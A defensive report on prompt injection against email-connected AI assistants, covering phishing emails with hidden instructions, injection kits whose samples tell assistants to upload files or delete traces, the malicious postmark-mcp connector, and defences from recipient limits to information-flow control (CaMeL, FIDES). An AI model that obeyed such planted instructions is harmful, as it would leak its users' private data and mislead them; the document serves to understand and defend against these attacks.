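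Reports of attacks often mix four kinds of evidence:

- **A researchers' demonstration** shows that an attack works on a product, usually with invented data. ShareLeak and Zenity's work are examples.
- **Injected text in a real email** shows that somebody is trying the method on real people.
- **An attempt that reached an assistant** needs a record showing that the model received the injected text.
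- **A confirmed theft** needs evidence that the assistant sent private data in a message to someone who had no right to it.

A security company that scans incoming mail can find injected text without outside help, but it would need the assistant's logs to learn what the assistant did next. Usually only the customer or the vendor can see those logs.

### Hidden instructions in phishing emails

On October 7, 2026, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the sample email looked like internal mail, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation.

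The email had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware. The email also contained hidden instructions for the assistant, which could make its summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had ignored the message might then go back and open it.

The attackers in this campaign wanted the assistant to persuade its user, and didn't need it to send anything. Barracuda's other examples had various aims:

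- Hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to add a fake priority action to its summary, changing a vendor's payment details.
- Hidden text in a CV told a screening tool to give the candidate 10 out of 10.
- A fake maintenance request tried to make a support bot reveal its configuration.
- Poisoned web documentation could make a coding assistant add a line to a program that steals login details.

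The support bot example resembles the first step of Zenity's attack. Barracuda also lists leaking data among the things that attackers could request through injected text. But Mascellino describes no example in which an assistant emails private data to an attacker.

Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's article doesn't report that any assistant followed the hidden instructions. They may not have reached a model at all. Attackers hid them in comments in the email's code, invisible text, encoded data and characters that take up no space on the screen. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, notes that what the model receives depends on how each tool extracts an email's text. For example, if a tool discards comments first, an instruction hidden in one never reaches the model.

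Arntz's article for Malwarebytes, which sells antivirus software, came out five days after Barracuda's report and repeats its findings, so the two reports count as one observation. KnowBe4's *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* also describes injection as a threat that bypasses an assistant's guardrails to compromise inbox data. KnowBe4 sells email filters and a product for managing the risks of agents.

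All three companies benefit if customers worry about this threat, which is a good reason to be wary of broad claims about its size but much less reason to doubt that Barracuda's sample was real. Barracuda apparently didn't claim that the campaign it reported was part of a huge wave, though it could have.

### Injected text often has another target

A year earlier, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) made a similar claim, saying that its analysts had found malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. Its example was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft had already fixed. The flaw shows how such an email could work, but not what the emails Barracuda found did.

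Other real phishing emails have contained text aimed at security software. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, describes a Gmail scam that may have contained hidden prompts for automated security analysis. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reports that Sublime Security, another email security company, found scammers using invisible text to make AI filters classify malicious emails as safe. If this trick works, the filter lets the scam into the inbox but doesn't send out any private data.

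Criminals have also tried injections on web pages. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text that pushed AI agents towards making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). The attackers wanted money and didn't use email.

### Injection tools for sale

Reports that criminals are building injection tools trace back to research by Proofpoint, which also sells email security. Its *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. The sellers offered separate generators for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) dates the research to July.

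Proofpoint shows samples of what the tools produce:

- **Email.** White text on a white background tells the assistant to upload sensitive files.
- **PDF.** An ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement contains an instruction to send all Excel files to an email address.
- **Calendar invitation.** The instruction looks like a meeting agenda. It asks the assistant to upload financial data and then delete the instruction. The invitation appeared in the target's calendar before the target had accepted it.
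- **Web advertisement.** The text description of an image asks an agent to steal passwords from files on the user's computer.

These samples are much closer to data theft than the emails Barracuda described. But only the PDF contains an instruction to send data by email, and Proofpoint considers it debatable whether an agent would process text in that part of the file. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, found nothing wrong with the PDF, which is unsurprising because its only malicious content was a sentence of text.

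Buyers of such a tool don't need to know how to write an injection. But an advertisement doesn't show that the tool works, and Proofpoint doesn't report how many people bought one, or any case of an assistant obeying the injections it produced. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and says that most reporting on injection is based on research and speculation, and little on attacks seen in use. This caution makes the report more credible, because Proofpoint would gain from a more alarming conclusion.

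Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while tricking people still works so well. It expects more criminals to target assistants as companies adopt more AI applications.

### Darktrace's rise of 90%

Darktrace, a security company that monitors customers' networks and email, has looked for signs of possible prompt injection since late 2025. In May 2026, *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (Addison, 2026) reported that the number of customer deployments showing such signs had risen 90% since the monitoring began.

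Addison doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could be from 10 customers to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. Darktrace's system scores emails partly on their density of prompt-like phrases, and gives extra weight to hidden text. Addison acknowledges that Darktrace can't always be certain what caused a match. The rise suggests that attackers are experimenting more, but the figure counts suspicious emails at customers' companies, not assistants that followed the instructions in them.

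Addison also says that injection has only "a handful" ("une poignée") of attested victims, but doesn't name any. The article's two examples are attack techniques. One of them, ShadowLeak, was a flaw in ChatGPT that let a hidden prompt in an email make a connected agent leak personal information. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

### The postmark-mcp package

The clearest criminal case began with software that developers installed themselves. Postmark, a service that other companies' programs use to send email, had published code for a connector that lets AI assistants use the service. The connector followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking assistants to tools and data.

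According to the security company Koi, a developer copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library of software packages. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 contained one extra line that blind-copied (BCC) every email to an outside address. The developer's server could then receive the password resets, invoices and internal memos that assistants sent, and the intended recipients wouldn't see the extra address.

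ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, 2025. Koi's software flagged the change, and Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies already on people's computers were not removed and could continue to leak email.

Postmark confirmed that the package impersonated the company and secretly copied emails to an outside server, and said it had no involvement. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes the same behaviour. The malicious code is therefore well established, but the amount of email stolen is much less certain.

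Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day  
300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day

Koi presents these figures as guesses, but they are easy to misread. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* says 3,000 to 15,000 emails were exposed, without mentioning that this was Koi's estimate for each day. It does warn that the real scope is unknown and may have been smaller.

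The estimate also counts each active download as a separate organisation, although one company can download a package many times. ThaiCERT puts the total before removal at just over 1,643 downloads, slightly more than one week's worth at Koi's rate. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim or counts the emails that reached the outside server. But Postmark says the package was stealing users' emails, and any assistant that sent mail through version 1.0.16 would have leaked that mail.

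### Why a malicious connector isn't a hijacked assistant

Suppose that Halden Pumps, the invented manufacturer, had installed a connector like this one. Marit Solberg asks the assistant to confirm an order, and the model makes the correct tool call:

```
send_email
  to:       orders@brevik-valves.example
  subject:  Order confirmation
  body:     [the order details]
```

The connector adds a line before sending the email:

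```
  bcc:      archive@outsider.example
```

The connector then returns a success message to the model. The model was never instructed to copy the email, and the message doesn't show that the connector did. Even a model that resisted every injection would therefore leak Marit's order. A confirmation dialog might not help either, because if it displayed only the model's request, Marit would see the supplier's address and approve the email.

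The malicious connector is also more reliable than an injection, because it copies every message itself, while an injection works only if the model follows it. But postmark-mcp could copy only the emails that passed through it, whereas a hijacked assistant can search for whatever the attacker wants, as Marit's did when it found the supplier prices.

Halden could avoid a fake connector by checking who published it or by reviewing each update before installing it, but neither check would stop a hijacked assistant from misusing a genuine one. The postmark-mcp case shows that criminals will target the mail that assistants send, but it isn't evidence that they have made an assistant follow injected instructions.

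### Why few known victims is weak evidence

Statements about the flaws that vendors have patched are mostly reassuring. Slack reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, and neither the US government's record of ShareLeak nor the ReLeak researchers reported any criminal use. Slack is the only vendor among these three sources, and none of their statements would cover an attack that nobody was able to notice.

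An email from a hijacked assistant is hard to detect because it comes from a real account. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test in which the attacker already controlled an employee's account and used Copilot to find information and write convincing messages. The test ended with the chief executive's account compromised and a fraudulent $250,000 transfer. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* says traditional security systems missed the activity because every email came from a legitimate, authenticated account.

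The test didn't use injection, so it doesn't show that Copilot would obey a stranger's email. But an email that a hijacked assistant sent from Marit's account would pass the same checks on the sender. Barracuda says its own monitoring service can detect activity after a break-in, so a company that looks beyond the sender may be able to notice such attacks.

The attacker's original email may also be inconspicuous. Addison notes that it needs no link or attachment and only has to sit in the inbox and look ordinary. In August 2026, Darktrace's *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* reported that the company's email product caught an injection by its unusual language and context, even though it had no malware, malicious links or warning signs in the sender's reputation. Darktrace was testing its own product, but the result suggests that companies can look for these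 emails.

To find out what happened next, a company needs records of what its assistant read and which tools it called. KnowBe4's *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk* says most organisations don't yet log agents' behaviour in enough detail. If the assistant uses Marit's account, the mail log may not show whether Marit or the assistant sent a message.

If most thefts go unnoticed, a lack of public cases is weak evidence that no thefts have happened. Suppose criminals had carried out ten thefts, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, that figure would be about 0.1%. The 5% and 50% are invented, because nobody knows the real probability.

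Koi found postmark-mcp because its software detected a change in a published package that outsiders could examine, so the discovery didn't depend on a victim noticing stolen mail. But a hijacked assistant may leave traces only in one company's mailboxes and logs, and the calendar invitation that Proofpoint found was meant to remove some of those traces.

There may also be few known victims because few criminals have tried this. Proofpoint's explanation is plausible: ordinary phishing still works well, so criminals who make money from it have little reason to learn a less reliable method.

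## Can limits on recipients stop the leak?

A recipient restriction is a rule outside the model that limits whom an assistant can message or invite, and a company can set one before any theft is confirmed. It would have stopped the theft from Halden Pumps, the invented manufacturer, because the assistant sent the supplier prices to an address that Halden had never dealt with. It does much less against an attacker who is already a customer or a colleague. It also can't stop an email to an approved recipient from leaking data through an image.

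### Where a company can set the limit

A firm limit on recipients has to be enforced outside the model. A company can instruct the assistant to write only to its own staff, and this will prevent some mistakes, but a hijacked assistant follows the attacker's instructions instead.

Copilot Studio lets the person who builds an agent fix the recipient in advance. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* describes two settings for each blank in a tool. The default, "Dynamically fill with AI", lets the model choose the value, while "Custom value" lets the builder enter it. A tutorial from Microsoft shows the same choice for the tools that a connector provides. If Halden fixed the recipient, a hijacked model could still fill in the rest:

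```
send_email
  to:       purchasing@halden-pumps.example   [fixed by Halden]
  subject:  Invoice query
  body:     [the contents of the spreadsheet]
```

The prices would go to Halden's own buyers. The limit on recipients holds even if the attacker fully controls the model, as long as the agent has no other tool for sending email.

The connector can also block a call. ChatGPT's workspace agents, which companies build for their own staff, have a feature called action constraints. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that the builder describes a restriction in ordinary language, the software turns it into a rule, and the builder reviews the rule. One of OpenAI's examples restricts an email action to addresses at a single domain. The builder should read such a rule closely, because a rule that accepted any address ending in "halden-pumps.example" would also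 accept addresses at "not-halden-pumps.example", which a stranger could register.

A mail server can enforce a limit on recipients no matter what the agent's builder chose. Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks, adds a label to the hidden headers of each email it sends through the Outlook connector. Microsoft's *Email exfiltration controls for connectors* explains how administrators can make Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, reject outgoing messages with this label. They can exempt particular workflows that need to email outsiders.

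A second label records whether the message is a new email, a forward or a reply. Microsoft's example rule rejects only new emails and forwards, so a reply to an attacker would get through. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Block Email Forwarding from Power Automate* (2020) gives a simpler rule that rejects all Power Automate email to outside recipients, including replies. A November 2026 update confirmed that this still works for the Outlook connector. The rule can miss email sent through custom connectors, direct web requests or other companies' email services. Neither guide mentions Copilot Studio agents, so a company should send a test email from its own agent and look for the label.

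Marit Solberg's assistant is harder to restrict this way because it sends from her account. If the server can't distinguish the assistant's messages from Marit's, a rule that stops the assistant from writing to outsiders also stops her.

Finally, a company can run a check just before each tool call. Comparing the recipient with an approved list is as hard to get around as a fixed recipient. A check for calls that look suspicious can be wrong, and an attacker can try to fool it.

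### What the products allow, and their defaults

Copilot Studio and ChatGPT's workspace agents let a company restrict who can receive messages or invites. The other products mostly rely on a person's approval or on administrators switching an action off.

| Product | How a company can limit sending | Default |
|---|---|---|
| **Copilot Studio** | Fix the recipient, block the email action, or reject the email at the server | The model chooses the recipient |
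| **Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork** | Block Cowork or individual plugins | Cowork asks before it writes to other people |
| **Google Workspace Studio** | Switch off sending, or require approval | Sending is on, with approval for sharing outside the company |
| **Agentforce** | Require confirmation | The agent asks before it sends email |
| **ChatGPT workspace agents** | Limit email to a domain, or switch off write actions | The agent asks before each write action |
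| **Claude in Gmail** | Switch off the connector or individual tools | Claude asks before it sends |

In Copilot Studio, every builder can use every connector until an administrator sets a data policy, according to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*. In a review of common mistakes, Microsoft (2026) observed that builders often add an email action for testing or notifications without restricting the recipient. The review includes ready-made searches that find agents whose model chooses the recipient and agents that send email to outside mailboxes.

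Microsoft announced a stricter system, advanced connector policies, in June 2026. According to a notice that the IT company itelio reposted, these policies block every certified connector and action until an administrator allows it. A company could therefore allow drafting messages but not sending them. The policies were off by default, and according to an update to the notice, Microsoft has disabled the feature and will announce a new date.

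For Cowork, PromptArmor listed controls over who can use the agent, which plugins it can load and which files it can reach. The list includes no limit on whom Cowork can email.

Automated "flows" that staff build with Gemini in Google's Workspace Studio could at first draft emails but not send them. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced in August that flows could now send them. Administrators can block individual Gmail and Calendar steps, as Google's *Allow or block Workspace service–specific steps* explains. They can do this for the whole company, a department or a group, but the steps are on by default, according to Google's *More granular admin controls for Workspace Studio steps and starters* (2026).

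In Google's *Require approval for flows*, the default approval setting for steps that share data outside the company is "Let user decide". This currently works like "Always", so a person must approve every such step. Google plans to let users approve these steps permanently, so a company that wants to keep the present behaviour should select "Always" before then. Custom steps and third-party connectors have separate approval settings, which default to "Never". This is harmless while those features are off, as they are by default, but an administrator who turns them on should also change their approval settings.

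ChatGPT administrators can limit the values that actions accept across a whole workspace, so they don't have to depend on each builder to add a constraint. They could easily confuse this control with "Manage domains", a setting described in OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, which restricts which accounts employees can connect to ChatGPT, not whom ChatGPT can email from those accounts.

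Claude gained the ability to send Gmail messages in August 2026, TechRadar reported. By default, it needs approval to send, reply or forward, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Owners of company accounts decide whether members can skip approval. The page describes no limit on recipients, but Anthropic lists drafting, replying, forwarding and sending as separate tools. Users can disable specific tools, so they could probably keep drafting and turn off the rest.

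In its statement after PipeLeak, Salesforce discussed confirmation of Agentforce's emails but not a list of allowed recipients. In Slack, the closest equivalent to such a list is a limit on channels. The builder of a ChatGPT workspace agent chooses the Slack channel where it operates, and everyone in that channel can read what it posts.

### Defender's check before each tool call

Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, can inspect a Copilot Studio agent's tool calls before they run. The documentation from Microsoft describes the process:

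1. The orchestrator chooses a tool and proposes a value for each blank, such as the recipient of an email.
2. Copilot Studio sends these values to Defender, with the model's reason for the call, the recent conversation, the results of earlier tool calls, and details of the user and the trigger.
3. Defender allows or blocks the call.
4. If Defender blocks it, the agent stops and tells the user.

Microsoft's two examples show that Defender's check can act early or late in an attack. With the finance agent, Defender blocks the search for sensitive information, so the agent has nothing to send. With the poisoned shared document, the agent reads the secret file, and Defender then blocks the email that would have leaked its contents. Microsoft presents these as scenarios and doesn't report how many attacks Defender catches or how many legitimate emails it blocks.

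The check isn't on by default. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, a Defender administrator and a Power Platform administrator must set it up together. If they don't also connect Defender to Microsoft 365, the check still blocks suspicious calls, but no alert appears in the Defender portal. If the agent runs in the background with no user to notify, the security team might then never learn of the attack.

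If Defender doesn't respond within one second, Copilot Studio runs the tool anyway by default. Administrators can choose to block the request instead, which is safer for an agent that handles customer records. However, a Defender outage would then stop the agent from working. Copilot Studio also skips the check for "classic" agents, which don't use the newer orchestrator.

Microsoft planned to make the check generally available on December 10, 2025, according to another notice that itelio reposted. Capsule found ShareLeak before that date, so the theft is poor evidence about how well the check works.

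A company can connect its own program in place of Defender. That program would receive the proposed recipient, so it could compare the address with a list and block any that isn't on it. An attacker can't get around such a check with persuasive wording, whereas Defender has to assess each call and could do so wrongly.

### Six rules against the four delivery routes

The table compares six possible rules. It assumes that the attacker is outside the company unless an entry mentions colleagues, and that the company applies the same rule to calendar guests and chat posts as to email. The entries are based on how the rules work, not on tests.

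| Rule | Message to an address the attacker names | Reply to an attacker who is a correspondent | Event or post the attacker can see | Link or image that contacts the attacker's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed recipient** | Blocks | Blocks, unless the attacker is that recipient | Blocks, if the attacker can't read the fixed channel or calendar | Allows |
| **Internal domain only** | Blocks | Blocks | Allows, if colleagues or guests can see it | Allows |
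| **Known contacts only** | Blocks | Allows | Allows, if a contact or colleague can see it | Allows |
| **Reply only** | Blocks | Allows | Allows, if the attacker is in the conversation | Allows |
| **Message to self only** | Blocks | Blocks | Allows, if others can see the user's calendar | Allows |
| **Draft only** | Blocks until a person sends it | Blocks until a person sends it | Blocks until a person publishes it | Allows, if opening the draft loads images |

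All six rules deal with the theft from Halden, in which the attacker supplied a new address. The rules are weakest in the last column because the recipient there may be legitimate. Cowork, for example, leaked files in a message it sent to its own user without asking. To prevent such leaks, a company has to remove outside images and links from what the assistant writes, or stop mail and chat programs from fetching them.

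Calendar events cause a similar problem. A rule that let the assistant write only to its user would still have allowed Miggo's calendar attack on Gemini. To prevent it, the company would need a rule about who can see the calendar.

Draft-only covers the most routes, but a person still sends the message, so its strength depends on whether that person notices the stolen data.

### When the attacker is the customer

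A reply-only rule stops the assistant from bringing a new person into a conversation, but it doesn't stop the assistant from replying to an attacker who started one. Microsoft's finance agent has an email tool that sends a confirmation to whoever wrote to the invoice mailbox. If an attacker wrote the email, the rule allows the reply to go to the attacker. Zenity's replica also sent the customer records back to the person who had written in.

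The rule is harder to apply to email because a sender can specify a separate address for replies. A message that seems to come from a known customer may therefore direct the answer to someone else. The program should check the address that will receive the reply and stop the model from copying in other people.

A rule that lets the assistant write only to known contacts has much the same weakness, because an attacker can become a contact by first sending a few ordinary questions. Some mail programs automatically save any address the user has written to. If the rule relies on that list, the assistant's harmless first reply could add the attacker to it, and the rule would then allow a second reply containing stolen data.

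A rule that lets the agent send messages only within the organization would stop these thefts, but an employee would then have to send each answer meant for a customer. In practice, an agent that answers customers could only draft its replies, and employees would again have to do much of the work it was supposed to save.

A better approach for such an agent is to restrict the data as well as the recipient. Suppose Halden builds an agent that tells customers when their pumps will arrive. The program, and not the model, could fill in whose orders to look up:

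```
find_orders
  customer:  [the sender's address, filled in by the program]
```

The agent would reply only to that address. An attacker who wrote in could extract only their own orders. If the attacker forged a customer's address, the reply would go to the real customer. If a genuine customer wrote from a private account, the agent would find no orders, and Halden's staff would have to handle the enquiry.

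### How an internal address can lead outside

Even a well-built internal-only rule checks the address on a message, while the message may reach people who don't work for the company.

- **Mailing lists.** A list at Halden's own domain may include contractors or suppliers. The rule has to check the list's members, or forbid the assistant from writing to lists at all.
- **Guests.** A rule that treats everyone in the company's Slack or Teams as internal also lets the assistant write to guests. For agents that post through someone's personal connection, OpenAI recommends a trusted Slack channel that contains only employees. Somebody also has to keep guests out of it later.
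- **Automatic forwarding.** A colleague's mailbox may forward everything to a private account. Exchange has a separate setting that blocks this, and Office 365 for IT Pros points out that the Power Automate rule doesn't replace it.
- **Compromised colleagues.** If an attacker has broken into a colleague's account, an email to that colleague is an email to the attacker. A fixed recipient reduces this risk, since the attacker would need that particular mailbox.
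- **Calendar attendees.** An invitation can carry a title and description to every guest. Claude can manage attendee lists as well as send email, so a company that restricted only its email tool would leave a second way to write to outsiders.

An assistant could also set up the forwarding itself. Anthropic's list of Gmail tools includes one that creates filters. A Gmail filter can forward messages, although Google first requires confirmation from the receiving address. The list doesn't show whether Claude's tool can create that kind of filter. Administrators should treat any tool that changes mail settings as one that might send mail.

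### Limits on who can start the agent

A company can also limit who or what can start an agent. Zenity Labs advises builders to list the exact addresses that can trigger an agent with an inbox, so that a stranger's email doesn't start it. Data policies in Copilot Studio can block event triggers altogether. For agents on a website or in a chat, Microsoft recommends requiring users to sign in, warns builders who turn this requirement off, and lets administrators forbid agents that lack it. A ChatGPT agent in Slack can respond to every message in its channel or only to messages that mention it.

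These limits work well for an internal help desk, where every legitimate request comes from an employee. They don't suit an agent that serves new customers, whose addresses the company can't list in advance. An attacker who has broken into a listed supplier's mailbox can still start the agent.

Restricting what can trigger an assistant doesn't restrict what it reads afterwards. In both the Halden theft and PipeLeak, an employee started the assistant, which then read a stranger's text. A company that wants to keep strangers' text away from the assistant also has to limit the sources it can read.

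*DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) discusses a Microsoft rule, then in preview, that stops Copilot from processing email from outside the company. The article calls the rule a sensible addition, despite some rough edges. It would have kept the fake invoice away from Marit's assistant, but also every supplier's quotes and delivery notices, which make up much of a buyer's mail.

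Limits on an agent's input and output can partly replace each other. An agent that reads only text written by trusted staff can be allowed to send more freely. For agents that process text from outsiders, *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a product profile by the security company Adversa AI, recommends allowing only internal recipients.

### Which jobs can bear the limits

An agent that routes enquiries, raises alerts or sends a daily report always writes to the same few people. Fixing the recipients in advance barely limits its usefulness, so there is little reason to let the model choose them. An agent that summarises meetings for a team can usually work under a rule that allows only internal recipients, although somebody will have to send the summary to any outside participants.

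Scheduling is harder because the assistant has to invite people from other companies. Halden could let the model choose the time and guests but have the program write the title and leave the description empty. This would remove most of the space for stolen data, but invitations would be less informative.

Recipient limits are least suited to a general assistant like Marit's. Marit writes to new suppliers, so a rule that blocks unfamiliar addresses will sometimes block a legitimate email. Halden could let the assistant send freely to approved suppliers and only draft messages to everyone else. That would have stopped the email to the invented billing address without affecting most of Marit's routine correspondence. But an approved supplier could still plant instructions telling the assistant to send it competitors' prices. The rule would allow the reply because it checks only who receives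 a message, not whether they should have the information in it.

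## Can software judge a message by where its contents came from?

A list of approved recipients would not stop Halden Pumps, the invented manufacturer, from sending one supplier another supplier's prices. To prevent that, software needs a record of where a message's contents came from and who may see them. In provenance tracking, a program outside the model labels each piece of data as the assistant reads it, copies the labels to whatever the assistant writes from that data, and checks them before a message goes out. The general method, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s.

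### The rule

Each item has one label listing the people allowed to read it and another showing whether its source is trusted. The list of readers can sometimes come from the data itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients.

Suppose the assistant used *n* items to write a message, and A₁ to Aₙ are the sets of people who may read them. The message may go to a set of recipients R only if

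R ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

and no untrusted content influenced the choice of R.

Every recipient must already have permission to read everything that went into the message, and the recipients must come from the user or another trusted source. The set of recipients, R, has to include everyone who can see the result. For a chat message, that means all members of the channel. For a calendar event, it would mean everyone who can see the event's details.

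If the software checked only the permitted readers, a hijacked assistant could still send unwanted messages, but only to people entitled to the contents. The assistant could still leak data by mistake if the software checked only who chose the recipients. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to handle unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own.

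### Three documents and two recipients

Marit Solberg asks the assistant to summarise three Halden documents and send the summary to Ingrid, the purchasing manager, and to Brevik Valves, a supplier. All three documents come from trusted sources.

| Document | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| **Delivery schedule** | Marit, Ingrid, Jonas, Brevik |
| **Valve order** | Marit, Ingrid, Brevik |
| **Supplier price list** | Marit, Ingrid, Jonas |

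Only Marit and Ingrid appear in all three rows, so they are the only permitted readers of the summary:

- **To Ingrid:** {Ingrid} ⊆ {Marit, Ingrid}, so the software allows the email.
- **To Brevik:** {Brevik} ⊄ {Marit, Ingrid}, so the software refuses.

Marit could get a summary to Brevik if it left out the price list, because Brevik is allowed to read the other two documents. But the assistant would have to write that summary without having read the price list, since the software can't tell which parts of a model's input influenced its answer and normally assumes that all of them did.

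The theft from Halden breaks both parts of the rule. The billing address wasn't a permitted reader of the prices, and the address came from a stranger's email.

### When the user points to an address in an email

Suppose Halden gets an email, apparently from a supplier, with a request to send some test certificates to the supplier's quality department and the address to use. Marit tells the assistant to send them, but the strict rule blocks the message because the address came from the email, not from Marit. Blocking it is right if an attacker wrote the email, but if the email is genuine, the assistant has failed at an ordinary task.

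The software could ask Marit to approve this one message. It could also let Marit vouch for the email, which changes the email's label to trusted. Researchers call this endorsement. It is risky because any instruction Marit overlooked in the email becomes trusted too.

Microsoft's researchers often use a looser rule, which allows a message if it meets either condition. If the certificates are public, everyone is a permitted reader, so the assistant could send them to any address. The looser rule also lets users share documents with new people. Marit's request to send the summary to Brevik would count as permission, as long as the assistant hadn't read anything untrusted first. But if Marit named the wrong supplier, the software would no longer protect Halden.

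Mail servers can verify a sender's address, so replying to the sender is safer than writing to an address in the message text. But a dishonest supplier can write from a genuine account, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that authentication shows where something came from, not whether it is safe.

### Planning before reading the mail

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in March 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. According to TechSpot, that model turns the user's request into a short program in a stripped-down version of Python. A second model reads the emails but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block a sensitive action or ask the user about it.

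For Marit's morning summary, the program might look like this:

```
emails  = read_mail("Inbox", "today")
summary = reading_model("Summarise these", emails)
show(summary)
```

The attacker's email can distort the summary but can't add a file search or an outgoing message, because the planner wrote the program before either model saw the email. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, until the CaMeL paper.

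The drawback is that the plan can't depend on what the emails say. If Marit asks the assistant to deal with whatever has come in, the planner can't know which actions to include. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the standard benchmark. None of the four standard attacks they used succeeded, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL completed only 38% of tasks, compared with 58% for the same model without a defence. Under attack, it averaged 165 seconds per task, compared with 11 without a defence. He and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used an older model, so these figures are only a rough guide to CaMeL's performance.

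The protection also depends on the interpreter tracking every route data can take. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses two examples from CaMeL's programming language to show that interpreters rarely track every route.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the assistant plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it under a name and shows the planner only the name. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to go to a colleague, the assistant works like this:

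1. It fetches the emails, and the planner sees only the name `#read_emails_0`.
2. It asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever is stored under that name. The software stores the summary as `#query_llm_0`.
3. It sends `#query_llm_0` to the colleague.

The planner chooses the recipient without reading the emails. If it needs information from them, it can send the separate model a yes-or-no question, which gives an attacker very little influence over the plan. If the planner reads the emails itself, the software treats its later decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

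Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they had removed misjudged cases, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary, no checks** | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
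| **Ordinary, with checks** | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| **FIDES, with checks** | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. However, averaged across the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 84%. The gap narrowed with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, which raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

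Many of the failures were intentional. For example, some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule forbids when the file is untrusted.

The software compares labels and ignores an email's wording, so zero successful attacks is more convincing here than it would be for a classifier. But the researchers knew in advance which fields AgentDojo's attacks would use and labeled them all "untrusted", whereas a company wouldn't know where attacks would appear. FIDES also tracks only direct copying of data. If an assistant writes to a supplier only when a price is above some limit, the supplier learns something about the price even if the message doesn't mention it.

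### Reducing the number of blocked tasks

Later systems are designed to complete more tasks under the same kind of rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, which is built on FIDES. Prudentia gives the planner the labels and rules, so the planner can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also prompt the user to endorse untrusted text. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human approval than FIDES did, and it reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

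*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) looks at what an assistant can do after the software blocks it. In this system, the assistant can start a temporary copy of itself to read an untrusted page. The copy returns a fixed form, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the software then discards the copy. The original assistant never reads the page, so it can keep using its tools. The copy could still put a false value in the form, so somebody has to decide whether to trust the answer.

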